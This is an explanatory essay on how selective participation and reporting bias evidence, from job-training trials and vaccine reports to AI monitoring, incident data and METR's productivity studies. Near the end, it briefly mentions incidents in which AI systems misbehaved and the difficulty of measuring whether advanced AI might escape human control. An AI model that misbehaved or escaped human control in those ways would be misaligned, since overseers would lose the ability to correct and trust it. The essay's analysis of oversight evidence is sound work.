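The Job Training Partnership Act funded more than 600 local centres that trained poor people for work. In the 1980s the Labor Department commissioned a randomised trial at centres that were to be chosen at random. *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates* (Heckman and Smith, 2000) reports that most of the centres first contacted refused, so the evaluators gave up on random selection. They approached more than 200 centres to find 16 that would take part, even though the department spent nearly $1 million covering centres' costs. The evaluators had also ruled out centres in large cities and those serving fewer than 500 people a year.

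Centres that declined mostly cited the ethics and bad publicity of turning people away by lottery. Taking part also meant recruiting enough applicants to fill a control group as well as the centre's courses.

In the 18 months after the lottery at those 16 centres, young men who had been offered training earned less than those who had not, and young women earned about the same either way. After these results, Congress cut the programme's youth budget from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

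To see how much the choice of centres mattered, Heckman and Smith drew 100,000 random sets of 15 centres from the 15 that had enrolled young people in the trial. The same centre could appear more than once in a set. For young men, the estimated effect was negative in 98% of the sets, but both negative and statistically significant in only 53%. For young women, it was negative in 70% of the sets.

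Some of that variation is probably chance. The average centre had only 117 young men and 153 young women in the trial, and statistical tests could not rule out that training worked equally well everywhere. But the simulation could understate the problem, because it drew only on centres that had agreed to take part. Larger evaluations suggest that real differences between places are common. In a Californian programme with over 3,000 people per county, the gain in earnings over three years ranged from $260 in Los Angeles County to $3,113 in Riverside County.

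Taking part can also change what an institution does. Heckman (2020) argues in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* that randomised trials assume choosing participants by lottery doesn't change the programme, though their supporters seldom mention this. The government paid training centres partly according to their trainees' later wages, so managers had a reason to pick people likely to do well. A centre that has to find extra applicants and let a lottery choose among them may end up training different people.

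The job-training trial therefore shows how many institutions may refuse, but not whether their refusal made the programme look better or worse. Heckman called the evidence on this point "indirect" and "hardly decisive" in the original 1992 version of the same paper, which Allcott quotes.

### A formula for the bias

*A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) credits Olsen and colleagues with deriving expressions for this kind of bias in 2013. The basic result can be derived in a few lines.

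Give each site an inclusion probability *p* and a result *e*, which could be the effect of a treatment or the error rate of an AI system. A site that is twice as likely to take part counts twice as much, on average, in the data. With many sites, the average that researchers see is therefore

mean(*p* × *e*) ÷ mean(*p*)

whereas the true average is mean(*e*). The covariance of two quantities measures how far they move together, and by definition

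mean(*p* × *e*) = mean(*p*) × mean(*e*) + covariance(*p*, *e*)

Dividing by mean(*p*) and subtracting the true average leaves the bias:

bias = covariance(*p*, *e*) ÷ mean(*p*)

A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations (SD), so the bias can also be written as

bias = correlation(*p*, *e*) × [SD(*p*) ÷ mean(*p*)] × SD(*e*)

The term in square brackets is the coefficient of variation of the inclusion probability, which measures how much sites' chances of taking part vary relative to the average chance. Degtiar and Rose list the same three ingredients: the chance of taking part varies, the effects vary, and the two are correlated. The formula doesn't include the number of sites, so adding sites that join for the same reasons as the existing ones leaves the bias unchanged.

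The formula also works when sites have already joined or stayed out, with *p* set to 1 for those that joined and 0 for the rest. Savings at all 111 Opower sites averaged 1.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, and the first ten sites were about 0.4 points above that average. With 10 of 111 sites joined, *p* has a coefficient of variation of 3.2. The correlation between being in the first ten and saving more must then have been about 0.3, since 0.3 × 3.2 × 0.45 is roughly 0.4. This fairly weak tendency for better sites to join first produced a large error because so few sites had joined.

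### A hundred hospitals with the same AI tool

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI tool and a regulator asks each to share its error rate. At 20 of them, specialist staff tune the tool and check its output. The error rate at these hospitals is 2%, and each has an 80% chance of sharing it because the staff already keep good records. The other 80 have no such staff. Their error rate is 5%, and each has a 10% chance of sharing it.

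On average, the regulator hears from 16 of the well-staffed hospitals and 8 of the others:

(16 × 2% + 8 × 5%) ÷ 24 = 3.0%

The average across all the hospitals is

(20 × 2% + 80 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 4.4%

The regulator's figure is 1.4 percentage points too low, although every hospital that replied gave a correct number.

The formula gives the same answer. The mean inclusion probability is 0.24. The mean of *p* × *e* is 0.72 (0.2 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 5). Subtracting 0.24 × 4.4 leaves a covariance of −0.336, and dividing that by 0.24 gives −1.4. The longer version multiplies the correlation of −1, the coefficient of variation of 1.17 and the standard deviation of the error rates, 1.2 points, which also gives −1.4. The correlation is this strong only because the example has two kinds of hospital. If it were −0.5 and nothing else changed, the bias would be −0.7 points.

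Changing the hospitals' willingness to share gives quite different results.

| Chance of sharing, 2% hospitals | Chance of sharing, 5% hospitals | Hospitals sharing, on average | Error rate in shared data | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 24 | 3.0% | −1.4 |
| 40% | 5% | 12 | 3.0% | −1.4 |
| 100% | 10% | 28 | 2.9% | −1.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 32 | 3.5% | −0.9 |
| 24% | 24% | 24 | 4.4% | 0 |
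| 10% | 80% | 66 | 4.9% | +0.5 |

The bias disappears when hospitals' willingness to share is unrelated to their error rates, as in the row where every hospital has a 24% chance of sharing.

The bias changes sign when the worse hospitals are more willing to share, as in the bottom row. That could happen if hospitals shared data mainly to get help with a tool that was giving them trouble. Allcott describes a similar possibility for trials of new programmes. An organisation that likes to try new things may already have several good programmes running, so one more adds less there than elsewhere. The gap in willingness is 70 points in both the top and bottom rows, but the bias is smaller in the bottom row because many more hospitals take part.

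A higher participation rate does not always make the estimate more accurate. If the regulator persuades the last few well-staffed hospitals to share, replies rise from 24 to 28 and the estimate gets slightly worse. Persuading eight of the reluctant hospitals removes about a third of the bias.

Some evidence comes from the selection of patients within institutions. *Bias through selective inclusion and attrition* examined 135 care providers that track how their own patients fare. The share of patients a provider included had no clear relation to the size of the bias (correlation −0.10), but providers with more missing final measurements tended to have more bias (correlation 0.48). Of the 29 providers with a sizeable overall bias, 16 looked better than they should have and 13 looked worse.

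### How often are willingness and results related?

The regulator in the example cannot work out the bias from the replies alone, because it does not know the error rates of the 76 hospitals that did not reply. Real studies usually have the same problem. Andrews and Oster suggest starting with the bias that measured traits can explain, then judging what share of the link between taking part and benefiting is due to those traits. If the share is half, the total bias is about twice the explained part. This method requires that the unmeasured traits bias the result in the same direction as the measured ones, or that the analyst knows they don't. In the Opower data, household traits predicted better results at the later sites, so scaling up that adjustment would have made the prediction even worse.

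Researchers can measure the bias directly only when they have results for everyone. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012) used an American reading programme with data on every school district in 15 states. It compared the programme's effect in all the districts with its effect in only those that had joined another education study, and made this comparison for 12 such studies. Andrews and Oster cite later work by Bell's team, and work by Allcott, as documenting this type of bias in practice.

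Uneven selection does not always have this result. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* examined where the British government had piloted employment and welfare schemes in England. Districts with many clients were considerably more likely to host a pilot, but the paper rejected the idea that officials directly favoured districts where a scheme would work better. However, it defined such districts narrowly and did not settle whether choosing districts with many clients could indirectly make the results look better.

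Researchers could reduce the risk by choosing sites differently. Most multi-site health trials use sites picked for convenience, according to *Optimized Probability Sampling of Study Sites to Improve Generalizability*. That study instead used a form of random sampling to select 6 sites representative of 30 candidates. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to choose sites that protects against specific threats, if researchers can name them in advance. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (Olsen, 2022) suggests capping the number of sites of each type so that the easiest ones to recruit do not fill the sample.

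In simulations reported by the Institute of Education Sciences, an American government research body, choosing sites at random or choosing sites that together resembled the whole population gave less biased results than hand-picking them, even when a large share of the chosen sites declined. The job-training evaluators might therefore have reduced bias somewhat by continuing to choose centres at random after the first refusals. But they recruited fewer than one in twelve of the centres they approached, so the sample would still have depended mostly on which centres agreed to take part.

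## Does what is known about trials carry over to data on AI?

The research on trials carries over fairly well to monitoring data that deployers agree to share. A hospital deciding whether to release its AI tool's error rate is in much the same position as a utility deciding whether to test Opower's letters, and the formula for the bias applies to both. The research carries over less well to incident reports, because people decide whether to file one after the harm has happened, and they often have something to gain or lose by filing it.

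### Monitoring data from willing deployers

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues point out in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) that researchers have some control over who is invited to a trial but almost none over who accepts, and that different factors may affect invitation and acceptance.

The distinction is useful for AI because the remedies differ. A regulator that has asked only the hospitals it already knows can ask others. If it has asked every hospital that uses the tool and most have refused, sending more invitations will not help. In either case, it needs some information about the hospitals outside the sample, just as Dahabreh and colleagues' methods for generalising from trials require data on eligible patients who were not invited.

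Taking part in a study can also change the result. Dahabreh and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone received a placebo, but only some, chosen at random, were first asked for informed consent. Those who were not asked reported better sleep. Similarly, staff at a hospital that has agreed to monitoring might check an AI tool's output more carefully, making its error rate lower than at an otherwise identical hospital that had refused.

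The comparison with trials becomes weaker when deployers can see their results before deciding whether to share them. A trial site normally agrees to take part before anyone knows the results. A hospital with a year of logs can check its error rate first and share it only if it is low. The formula still gives the size of the bias, but the correlation between sharing and error rates will probably be stronger, because the hospital bases its decision on the error rate itself. A regulator could avoid this by getting hospitals to commit, before they start using the tool, to sharing their error rates.

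### Selecting participants and selecting outcomes

Researchers select a trial's participants before randomly assigning them to treatments, so the comparison between treatments stays fair. Incident reports are selected after the outcome, because a case enters the data only when something goes wrong and somebody chooses to report it. That choice may depend on which system was involved.

Here is an invented example in which the outcome data put two AI systems in the wrong order.

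| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of harms reported | 3% | 30% |
| Reports | 30 | 60 |

System B has twice as many reports as A, although it is five times safer. Perhaps the company that deploys B has a safety team and a simple reporting form, while A's deployer worries about lawsuits and makes complaints hard to file. A reader who sees only the reports would choose the more dangerous system.

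If two systems are used equally, the ratio of their reports equals the ratio of their harms multiplied by the ratio of their reporting rates. A causes 5 times as many harms as B, but its users report them at a tenth of the rate, so A has half as many reports (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). The more harmful system looks safer whenever its reporting rate is lower by a larger factor than its harms are higher. If users of B reported 15% of harms instead of 30%, both systems would have 30 reports and would look equally safe.

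An unrepresentative group of participants would have done much less damage. Imagine that researchers follow 100,000 uses of each system, all by careful people who suffer half the usual rate of harm, and count every harm themselves. They find 50 harms for A and 10 for B. Both figures are too low for ordinary users, but B still comes out five times safer. (This assumes that care reduces harm by the same proportion on both systems.)

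Random assignment would not fix the problem with the incident reports either. If the researchers assigned each user to A or B by lottery and then waited for voluntary reports, they would still receive about 30 and 60. Randomisation makes the two groups of users alike, but it can't make their harms equally likely to reach the researchers.

### How different can reporting rates be?

Researchers have measured large gaps in reporting for vaccines and drugs, so a tenfold gap is plausible. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues studied the American system to which doctors, manufacturers and the public report suspected vaccine reactions. They compared the number of reports per dose with the rate of the same reactions in the health records of about 9 million people.

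Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, is hard to overlook. Even so, the reporting system captured only 13% of cases after seasonal flu vaccines, compared with 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Officials had promoted reporting during the pandemic, which may explain much of the difference.

Reporting also varied between groups who received the same vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, the system captured an estimated 55% of cases among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same age. The military had its own reporting policy, but the 55% estimate rests on only five reports.

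These differences distort comparisons between products. There were 1.33 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses of the pandemic vaccine and 0.59 per million doses of the 2012–13 seasonal vaccine, so the syndrome looked more than twice as common after the pandemic one. In the health records the rates were 6.08 and 4.94, a difference of less than a quarter. The records contained only 9 and 14 cases, so the true difference is uncertain, but differences in how often cases were reported could easily explain most of the gap in the reports.

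Some kinds of harm are also much more likely than others to be reported. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022), a study by employees of the drugs' manufacturer, followed 246 Peruvian patients using glaucoma drops. Staff phoned the patients three times over 60 days and recorded 94 reactions, all mild, of which 76 were eye irritation. The company's voluntary reports from 13 countries included 75 reactions, of which only 19 were eye irritation and at least 18 were moderate or severe.

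The follow-up had 246 patients, so it could easily have missed rare, severe reactions. But that doesn't explain why irritation made up 81% of reactions in the follow-up and only 25% in the reports. Taken at face value, the figures imply that other reactions were about 12 times as likely as irritation to be reported ((56 ÷ 18) ÷ (19 ÷ 76)).

Reporting rates can change over time too. Contreras-Salinas and colleagues note that patients and doctors often see no need to report a reaction that is already well known. Publicity can increase reports without any increase in the events themselves, which is called stimulated reporting. If System A's harms halved to 500 but news coverage raised the share reported from 3% to 12%, its reports would double from 30 to 60, and the system would wrongly appear to be getting more dangerous.

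No one can check most AI incident data the way Miller and colleagues checked vaccine reports, because that check needs a second source that captures nearly every case. Mengesha and colleagues write that such sources rarely exist for AI harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, warns that accumulated incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

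### Crash reports from cars that partly drive themselves

American crash data show the two-system problem in a real use of AI. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The driver-assistance systems covered steer and control speed while the driver stays alert.

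A carmaker can report only the crashes it learns about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash. Other manufacturers rely on customers to tell them, and a customer may not mention that the driving automation was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a company whose cars transmit data better may report more crashes than its competitors because it hears about more of them. Companies also do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. When NHTSA first released the data, it said no one could use them to compare manufacturers' safety.

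The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, has asked for standardised reporting of miles travelled. It made the request in connection with a study comparing crashes of highly automated vehicles with those of human drivers. The regulator, NHTSA, declined in May 2026 to add mileage to the reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes them as an early warning of possible defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says investigators can ask a company for its mileage when they need it.

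This is a reasonable defence, since a few reports of cars making the same mistake may be enough to justify an investigation. But it does not support ranking carmakers by their number of crashes. Mileage would help with such a ranking but would not be enough, since the reports put systems A and B in the wrong order even though each was known to have had a million uses.

### Records that trials keep and AI deployers often lack

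Trials have written eligibility rules, which define the people the results are meant to apply to. Staff can also log everyone they screen, including those who refused or were never invited. Researchers can use such a log to see how participants differ from other eligible patients. The counts of cancer patients lost before enrolment depended on records of this kind.

Many AI systems have no equivalent. People use a general chatbot for whatever they like, and Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public. Analysts have to estimate the denominator from other sources. For example, the researchers suggest estimating how many people encounter fraud with cloned voices by combining census data with surveys of how often people of different ages encounter scams.

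Trials also try to keep the treatment the same. Dahabreh and colleagues explain that generalising from a trial requires either a single version of the treatment or versions that all have the same effect. Their example is surgery for obesity, which seems to have better outcomes in hospitals that perform it often. If only those hospitals join a trial, the operation that other patients receive later may be a different treatment in practice.

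AI systems routinely break this assumption because developers update them. If a developer fixed a fault in System A halfway through the year, 900 of its 1,000 harms might belong to the old version and 100 to the new one. The annual total would be a poor guide to the version people are now using. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems that act with little supervision. They expect past losses to become outdated quickly because, by their estimate, the length of tasks such systems can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

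Analysts often cannot tell from incident records which version of a system was involved. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools the system was using. Carmakers give NHTSA the version of the automation involved in a crash, but they can ask the agency to keep it confidential.

AI should be easier to study than medicine in one respect. Software can automatically record every use, along with the version and the time, so a complete log could serve the same purpose as a screening log if researchers could see it.

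### When programmers would not work without AI

Researchers who run a randomised experiment can record the outcomes themselves instead of depending on voluntary reports. But they need participants willing to accept whichever group they are randomly assigned to. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble finding such participants for an experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster.

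The programmers were experienced contributors to open-source software, whose code is public. They described each task they planned to do, and METR then chose at random whether they could use AI for it. METR estimated the effect of AI by comparing how long the two groups of tasks took. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It recruited 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part before, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

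| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest a modest gain in speed, though both intervals include no change. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. More programmers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

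Suppose, for example, that half of a programmer's tasks take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, while the other half take 10 hours without AI and 5 with it. AI saves 30% of the time across all the tasks. But if the programmer submits only the tasks on which AI helps little, the experiment will find a saving of 10%. Because the lottery works perfectly, that figure is correct for the submitted tasks, but it is only a third of the overall saving.

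METR's experiment is biased toward understating the gains from AI, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were the most likely to be left out. Allcott found the opposite bias in Opower's early trials, which overstated the savings.

Some selection also happened after the tasks were randomly assigned. Programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. This is a more serious problem than an unusual set of tasks, because it undermines the comparison between working with and without AI that randomisation was supposed to protect.

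The size of the bias is uncertain. METR believes that programmers stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI, but the lower pay probably contributed. METR's earlier study also showed that programmers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, so the tasks they held back may not all have been the ones where it would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, gives a speedup of 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour large effects, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%. Its author uses the 20% figure to explore possible selection effects, not as a best guess.

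The participants, not an intermediary, caused this problem by refusing to join, holding back tasks or leaving them unfinished. METR's experience is therefore not evidence about gatekeepers, but it shows that a randomised study of AI can lose the cases that matter most even when researchers deal directly with participants.

METR was at least able to learn the likely direction of the bias by asking participants which tasks they had left out. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. Another option is to assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects it would worsen the bias in which programmers take part, since half would have to give up AI altogether.

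## What do developers and deployers see, and why do they share so little of it?

Software can record every use of an AI system, but a single company seldom has the whole record. How much a developer sees depends on how customers access its model, and deployers often have the part it lacks. Both have reasons not to share what they know.

In an invented example, a mortgage adviser at a bank asks a language model to summarise an applicant's payslips. The model treats a one-off bonus as regular pay, the bank lends the applicant more than he can afford, and a year later he stops paying. Anyone who wants to know how often this happens needs the payslips, the summaries and a record of what happened to the loans.

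### Who could find the misread payslip?

If the adviser used the developer's own app, the developer has the payslip, the summary and any thumbs-down the adviser gave, but it never finds out about the loan. The bank may know even less, because staff sometimes use personal accounts for work even when their employer provides an approved tool. The bank's files then contain a figure for the applicant's income and no sign that AI produced it.

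The bank might instead connect its own software to the model through a programming interface (API), which sends text to the developer's servers and returns the reply. The developer processes every payslip and summary, and normally keeps them for a limited time to check for abuse. But the requests all come from the bank's account, so the developer may be unable to tell one adviser from another or see which summaries they corrected. Often another firm operates between the developer and the bank, selling the same mortgage software to dozens of banks. Rao and colleagues cite a review of transparency at AI developers, which concluded that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer finds out and tells them.

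Many large companies rent models from a cloud host such as Amazon or Microsoft. Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that the models' developers cannot see customers' prompts or the replies. A customer can keep its own log, but only if it turns logging on.

Some API customers have an agreement that the developer will not retain their data. The developer's automatic filters can still check each request for misuse as it passes through, but nobody at the developer can go back a year later and look at the payslip. If the bank downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can run the model on its own computers and the developer sees nothing.

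| How the bank uses the model | What the developer can see | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's personal account in the developer's app | Payslips, summaries, feedback | The loan, with no sign of AI |
| API | Payslips and summaries, for a limited time | Its own logs, advisers' corrections, the loan |
| API, no data retention | Text in passing, results of automatic checks | The same as with the ordinary API |
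| Cloud host | Little beyond total use | Logs if switched on, corrections, the loan |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Whatever it chooses to record |

Calculating an error rate requires both the model's output and the right answer. When the adviser uses a personal account, the developer has the output and the bank has the loan, so neither could calculate the rate alone. With downloaded weights, the bank could calculate it, but someone would have to compare a sample of summaries with the payslips. Waiting for loans to go bad would take years, and the defaults would be an unreliable sign of model errors because people also stop paying when they lose their jobs.

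Feedback buttons are a poor substitute. A participant in one of Rao and colleagues' workshops expected people to ignore automatic feedback requests unless they were unhappy. The adviser in the example wouldn't have pressed the button, because the summary looked fine.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Eight clearly described rewards for outsiders who report faults, and six described monitoring their models' output. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to trace or monitor that output downstream. The companies may do more than they publish.

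### What the companies' own studies leave out

Developers publish some of what they see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a tool called Clio in December 2024 to study conversations without having staff read them. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group without personal details. The first study covered a million conversations from free and paid individual accounts, but left out businesses that used Claude through the API or a cloud host.

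Clio also drops groups with too few users, because a description of a tiny group could identify someone. This removes rare events, which include many serious harms. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's creators as acknowledging a trade-off between privacy and detail. The creators also accept that the tool cannot establish what users intended and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

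The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports built on Clio, has since filled part of the gap. Its September 2025 edition added a million exchanges from Anthropic's API. In 77% of those, the customer handed Claude a task to complete with little collaboration, compared with about half of conversations in the app. Data from the app alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how businesses use the model.

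Even with both figures, the overall share is unknown because it depends on how much use goes through the API. It would be about 55% if the API accounted for a fifth of all use (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 77%) and about 64% if it accounted for half. The index drew equal samples from the two channels, so we cannot use the samples to work out how large each channel is. Neither sample includes customers of cloud hosts.

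The January 2026 edition added an estimate of how often Claude completed tasks successfully, which Claude itself judged from the text of each exchange. Claude could not check what happened afterwards, so a fluent summary with the bonus in the wrong place might well have counted as a success.

OpenAI's equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which its staff wrote with academic economists. They used software to classify a sample of more than a million conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. But the sample came from individual accounts, so it excluded offices that bought ChatGPT for their staff. The researchers also left out people who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their conversations, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts.

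Most of these exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, and some protect people who asked for privacy. But they would damage a study of harm. Banned accounts are an obvious place to look for misuse, teenagers are among the users people worry about most, and someone might delete a conversation because it went badly.

### Records that a court can demand

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, is the fullest account of why companies monitor and share less than outsiders would like. NIST is the American standards agency, and its AI centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal officials, companies, academics and outside evaluators. The team then sorted the participants' comments by theme, together with excerpts from 87 papers. (The report gives the total attendance as over 250, but the figures it lists for the three workshops add up to 216.)

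One participant complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and another said that some organisations benefit from hiding information that would be useful to society. The comments are anonymous and come from the organisers' notes rather than recordings. They show which obstacles people in the field think of, but not how much evidence each one removes.

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that its major contributors would include companies, which have the engineers and technical detail to explain failures. Eight years after he began the work, the shared system has not developed as he hoped, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) he puts much of the blame on liability.

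In American law, someone who sues a company for damages has to show that they were harmed. An incident report describes harm and often explains what the company did wrong. In discovery, each side of a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, so a company that writes an honest report may be preparing evidence for its opponents. This gives companies a reason not to record failures, especially the companies that understand those failures best.

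McGregor thinks the legal danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Courts have begun to treat digital services as products that can be defective, and people have brought several such cases against OpenAI.

The argument is convincing but limited, because McGregor has no count of incidents that companies declined to record or share. Keeping no records also carries legal risks, since a company that never checked its product may look negligent. A court could also demand the complaints, bug reports and other "incident analogues" that McGregor says many companies collect.

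Liability probably does most to discourage the step in between, which is connecting 40 complaints to one fault and explaining the harm it caused. The bank in the example might keep every complaint about unaffordable loans but never check whether the same software had summarised all the payslips. Outsiders would then lack both the data and the analysis, and might not be able to do the analysis themselves even if the complaints became public.

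McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could well make products safer, but it would add nothing to public knowledge, and involving lawyers may make the original reports even harder for outsiders to obtain. Doctors have similar worries about liability. McGregor says aviation shows that another arrangement is possible, because people there report failures believing that the system exists to prevent a repeat rather than to punish them.

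### Secrets, promises and cost

Companies that are not worried about lawsuits may still want to protect trade secrets. A useful account of a failure might reveal how the developer trained the model, what data it used or how its safety filters work. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes the details permanently loses the protection for them.

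Competition also discourages companies from publishing facts that aren't secret. If one bank announced that its mortgage tool misreads 3% of payslips, rivals with worse tools could stay silent and look better. A bank would be more willing to publish if it knew the others had to do the same, and legal reporting duties are one way to require this. Workshop participants also described pressure to release products quickly, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, which leaves less time to set up monitoring.

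Privacy also limits what companies can share, but this limit protects people other than the company. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues add that developers often promise business customers that nobody else will see their data. Removing names may not make the logs anonymous, since timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify that person.

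The bank therefore has good reason not to publish its applicants' payslips, but that does not prevent it from publishing how many summaries it checked and how many were wrong. Privacy limits how far outsiders can investigate a particular failure, but it is a weak excuse for withholding simple counts that are large enough not to identify anyone.

Monitoring also costs money, particularly when people have to check the results. Long tasks that an AI system carries out by itself are especially expensive to monitor. Some organisations lack staff who know what to look for. Approval can also be slow, and one workshop participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a low-risk field study.

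Developers could build monitoring into their products, but one participant thought they had no incentive to do so unless customers would pay for it. Customers may have good reason not to. Suppose monitoring the mortgage tool would cost the bank $200,000 a year and prevent $150,000 of its own losses. The bank would lose money by paying for it. But if nine other banks used the same tool, and each could avoid $50,000 of losses by learning about its faults, monitoring would be worth $600,000 to the ten banks together, three times its cost.

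The ten banks could all benefit from splitting the cost, but they would first have to agree to tell one another about their failures, which raises the liability problem again.

### Contracts that restrict what customers can say

A deployer that wants to speak openly may have signed a contract that forbids it. Such contracts are best known from American health-record software, the kind of product that includes the Epic sepsis tool.

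In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda wrote in *JAMA*, a medical journal, that software companies' contracts often made hospitals and doctors responsible for errors, even when faulty software had contributed. The justification was that a trained professional should have caught the mistake. Contracts could also stop customers from telling others about faults, so a hospital could be held responsible for an error and barred from warning other hospitals about the fault behind it.

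Two years later the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended that the government ensure customers could share safety information about these products, including screenshots. But the clauses remained in use. In 2015 the news organisation Politico used public-records requests to obtain 11 contracts with six large software companies. All but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. The companies defended such terms as protection for their intellectual property.

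Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, and the health department issued detailed rules in 2020. Makers of certified health-record software could no longer stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience of using it. They could still restrict some communications, such as those about parts of the software that users never see.

The rules came 11 years after the *JAMA* article, even though they covered only one industry, which the government subsidised and certified. They do not help a bank or a school that buys AI software. No one can say how many warnings the old clauses suppressed, because customers who obeyed them left no record of what they would have reported.

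Outside researchers can face restrictions even without signing a special contract. In 2024, more than 100 of them signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing. Companies' terms of use could forbid the requests that such testing requires, and researchers who made those requests risked losing their accounts.

### When openness pays

Companies still have some reasons to collect and share evidence. The most dependable is that evidence helps engineers improve the product. A developer that knows which payslips its model misreads can fix the fault and test for it before the next release. Many developers pay outsiders to report security flaws for the same reason.

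But the developer gets all of that benefit from having the evidence, without publishing any of it, so sharing has to bring a further reward.

Customers may give companies a reason to share information. A hospital or bank choosing between two products might prefer the developer that reports its failures, and McGregor argues that incident records are the best way for companies to show that their technology is getting safer. Insurers could give companies another reason, because they need records of past losses to set premiums and can charge more to companies that will not supply them. In either case, the company can usually share the information privately. A developer trying to impress customers will also be more willing to show them a falling error rate than a rising one, so willingness to share becomes correlated with good results.

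Developers sometimes publish bad news. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Such announcements are valuable, but the company still chooses which incidents to describe and how much to explain.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept for an unrepaired security flaw, since a public description could allow others to exploit it. Keeping commercially sensitive information secret mainly protects the company, though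 it may also benefit the public if publishing a method would help less careful developers catch up.

Anthropic's solution is to let outside evaluators see confidential information and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

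Ajeya Cotra objects that evaluators cannot simply verify a company's safety claims the way this arrangement suggests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to confirm or refute, so evaluators have to rely on their own judgement. Cotra argues that the evidence needs to be public because the field cannot develop safety standards from judgements that nobody else can examine.

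This objection is stronger against secrecy about new and disputed risks than against secrecy about routine errors. Outsiders could agree fairly easily on what counts as a misread payslip, so an auditor could check a sample and publish the error rate without revealing any documents. Nobody has such a simple test for how much AI is speeding up AI research, which was the subject of METR's assessment.

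### What METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish

Three of METR's publications from autumn 2026 show how much the terms of access can vary, even between the same two organisations.

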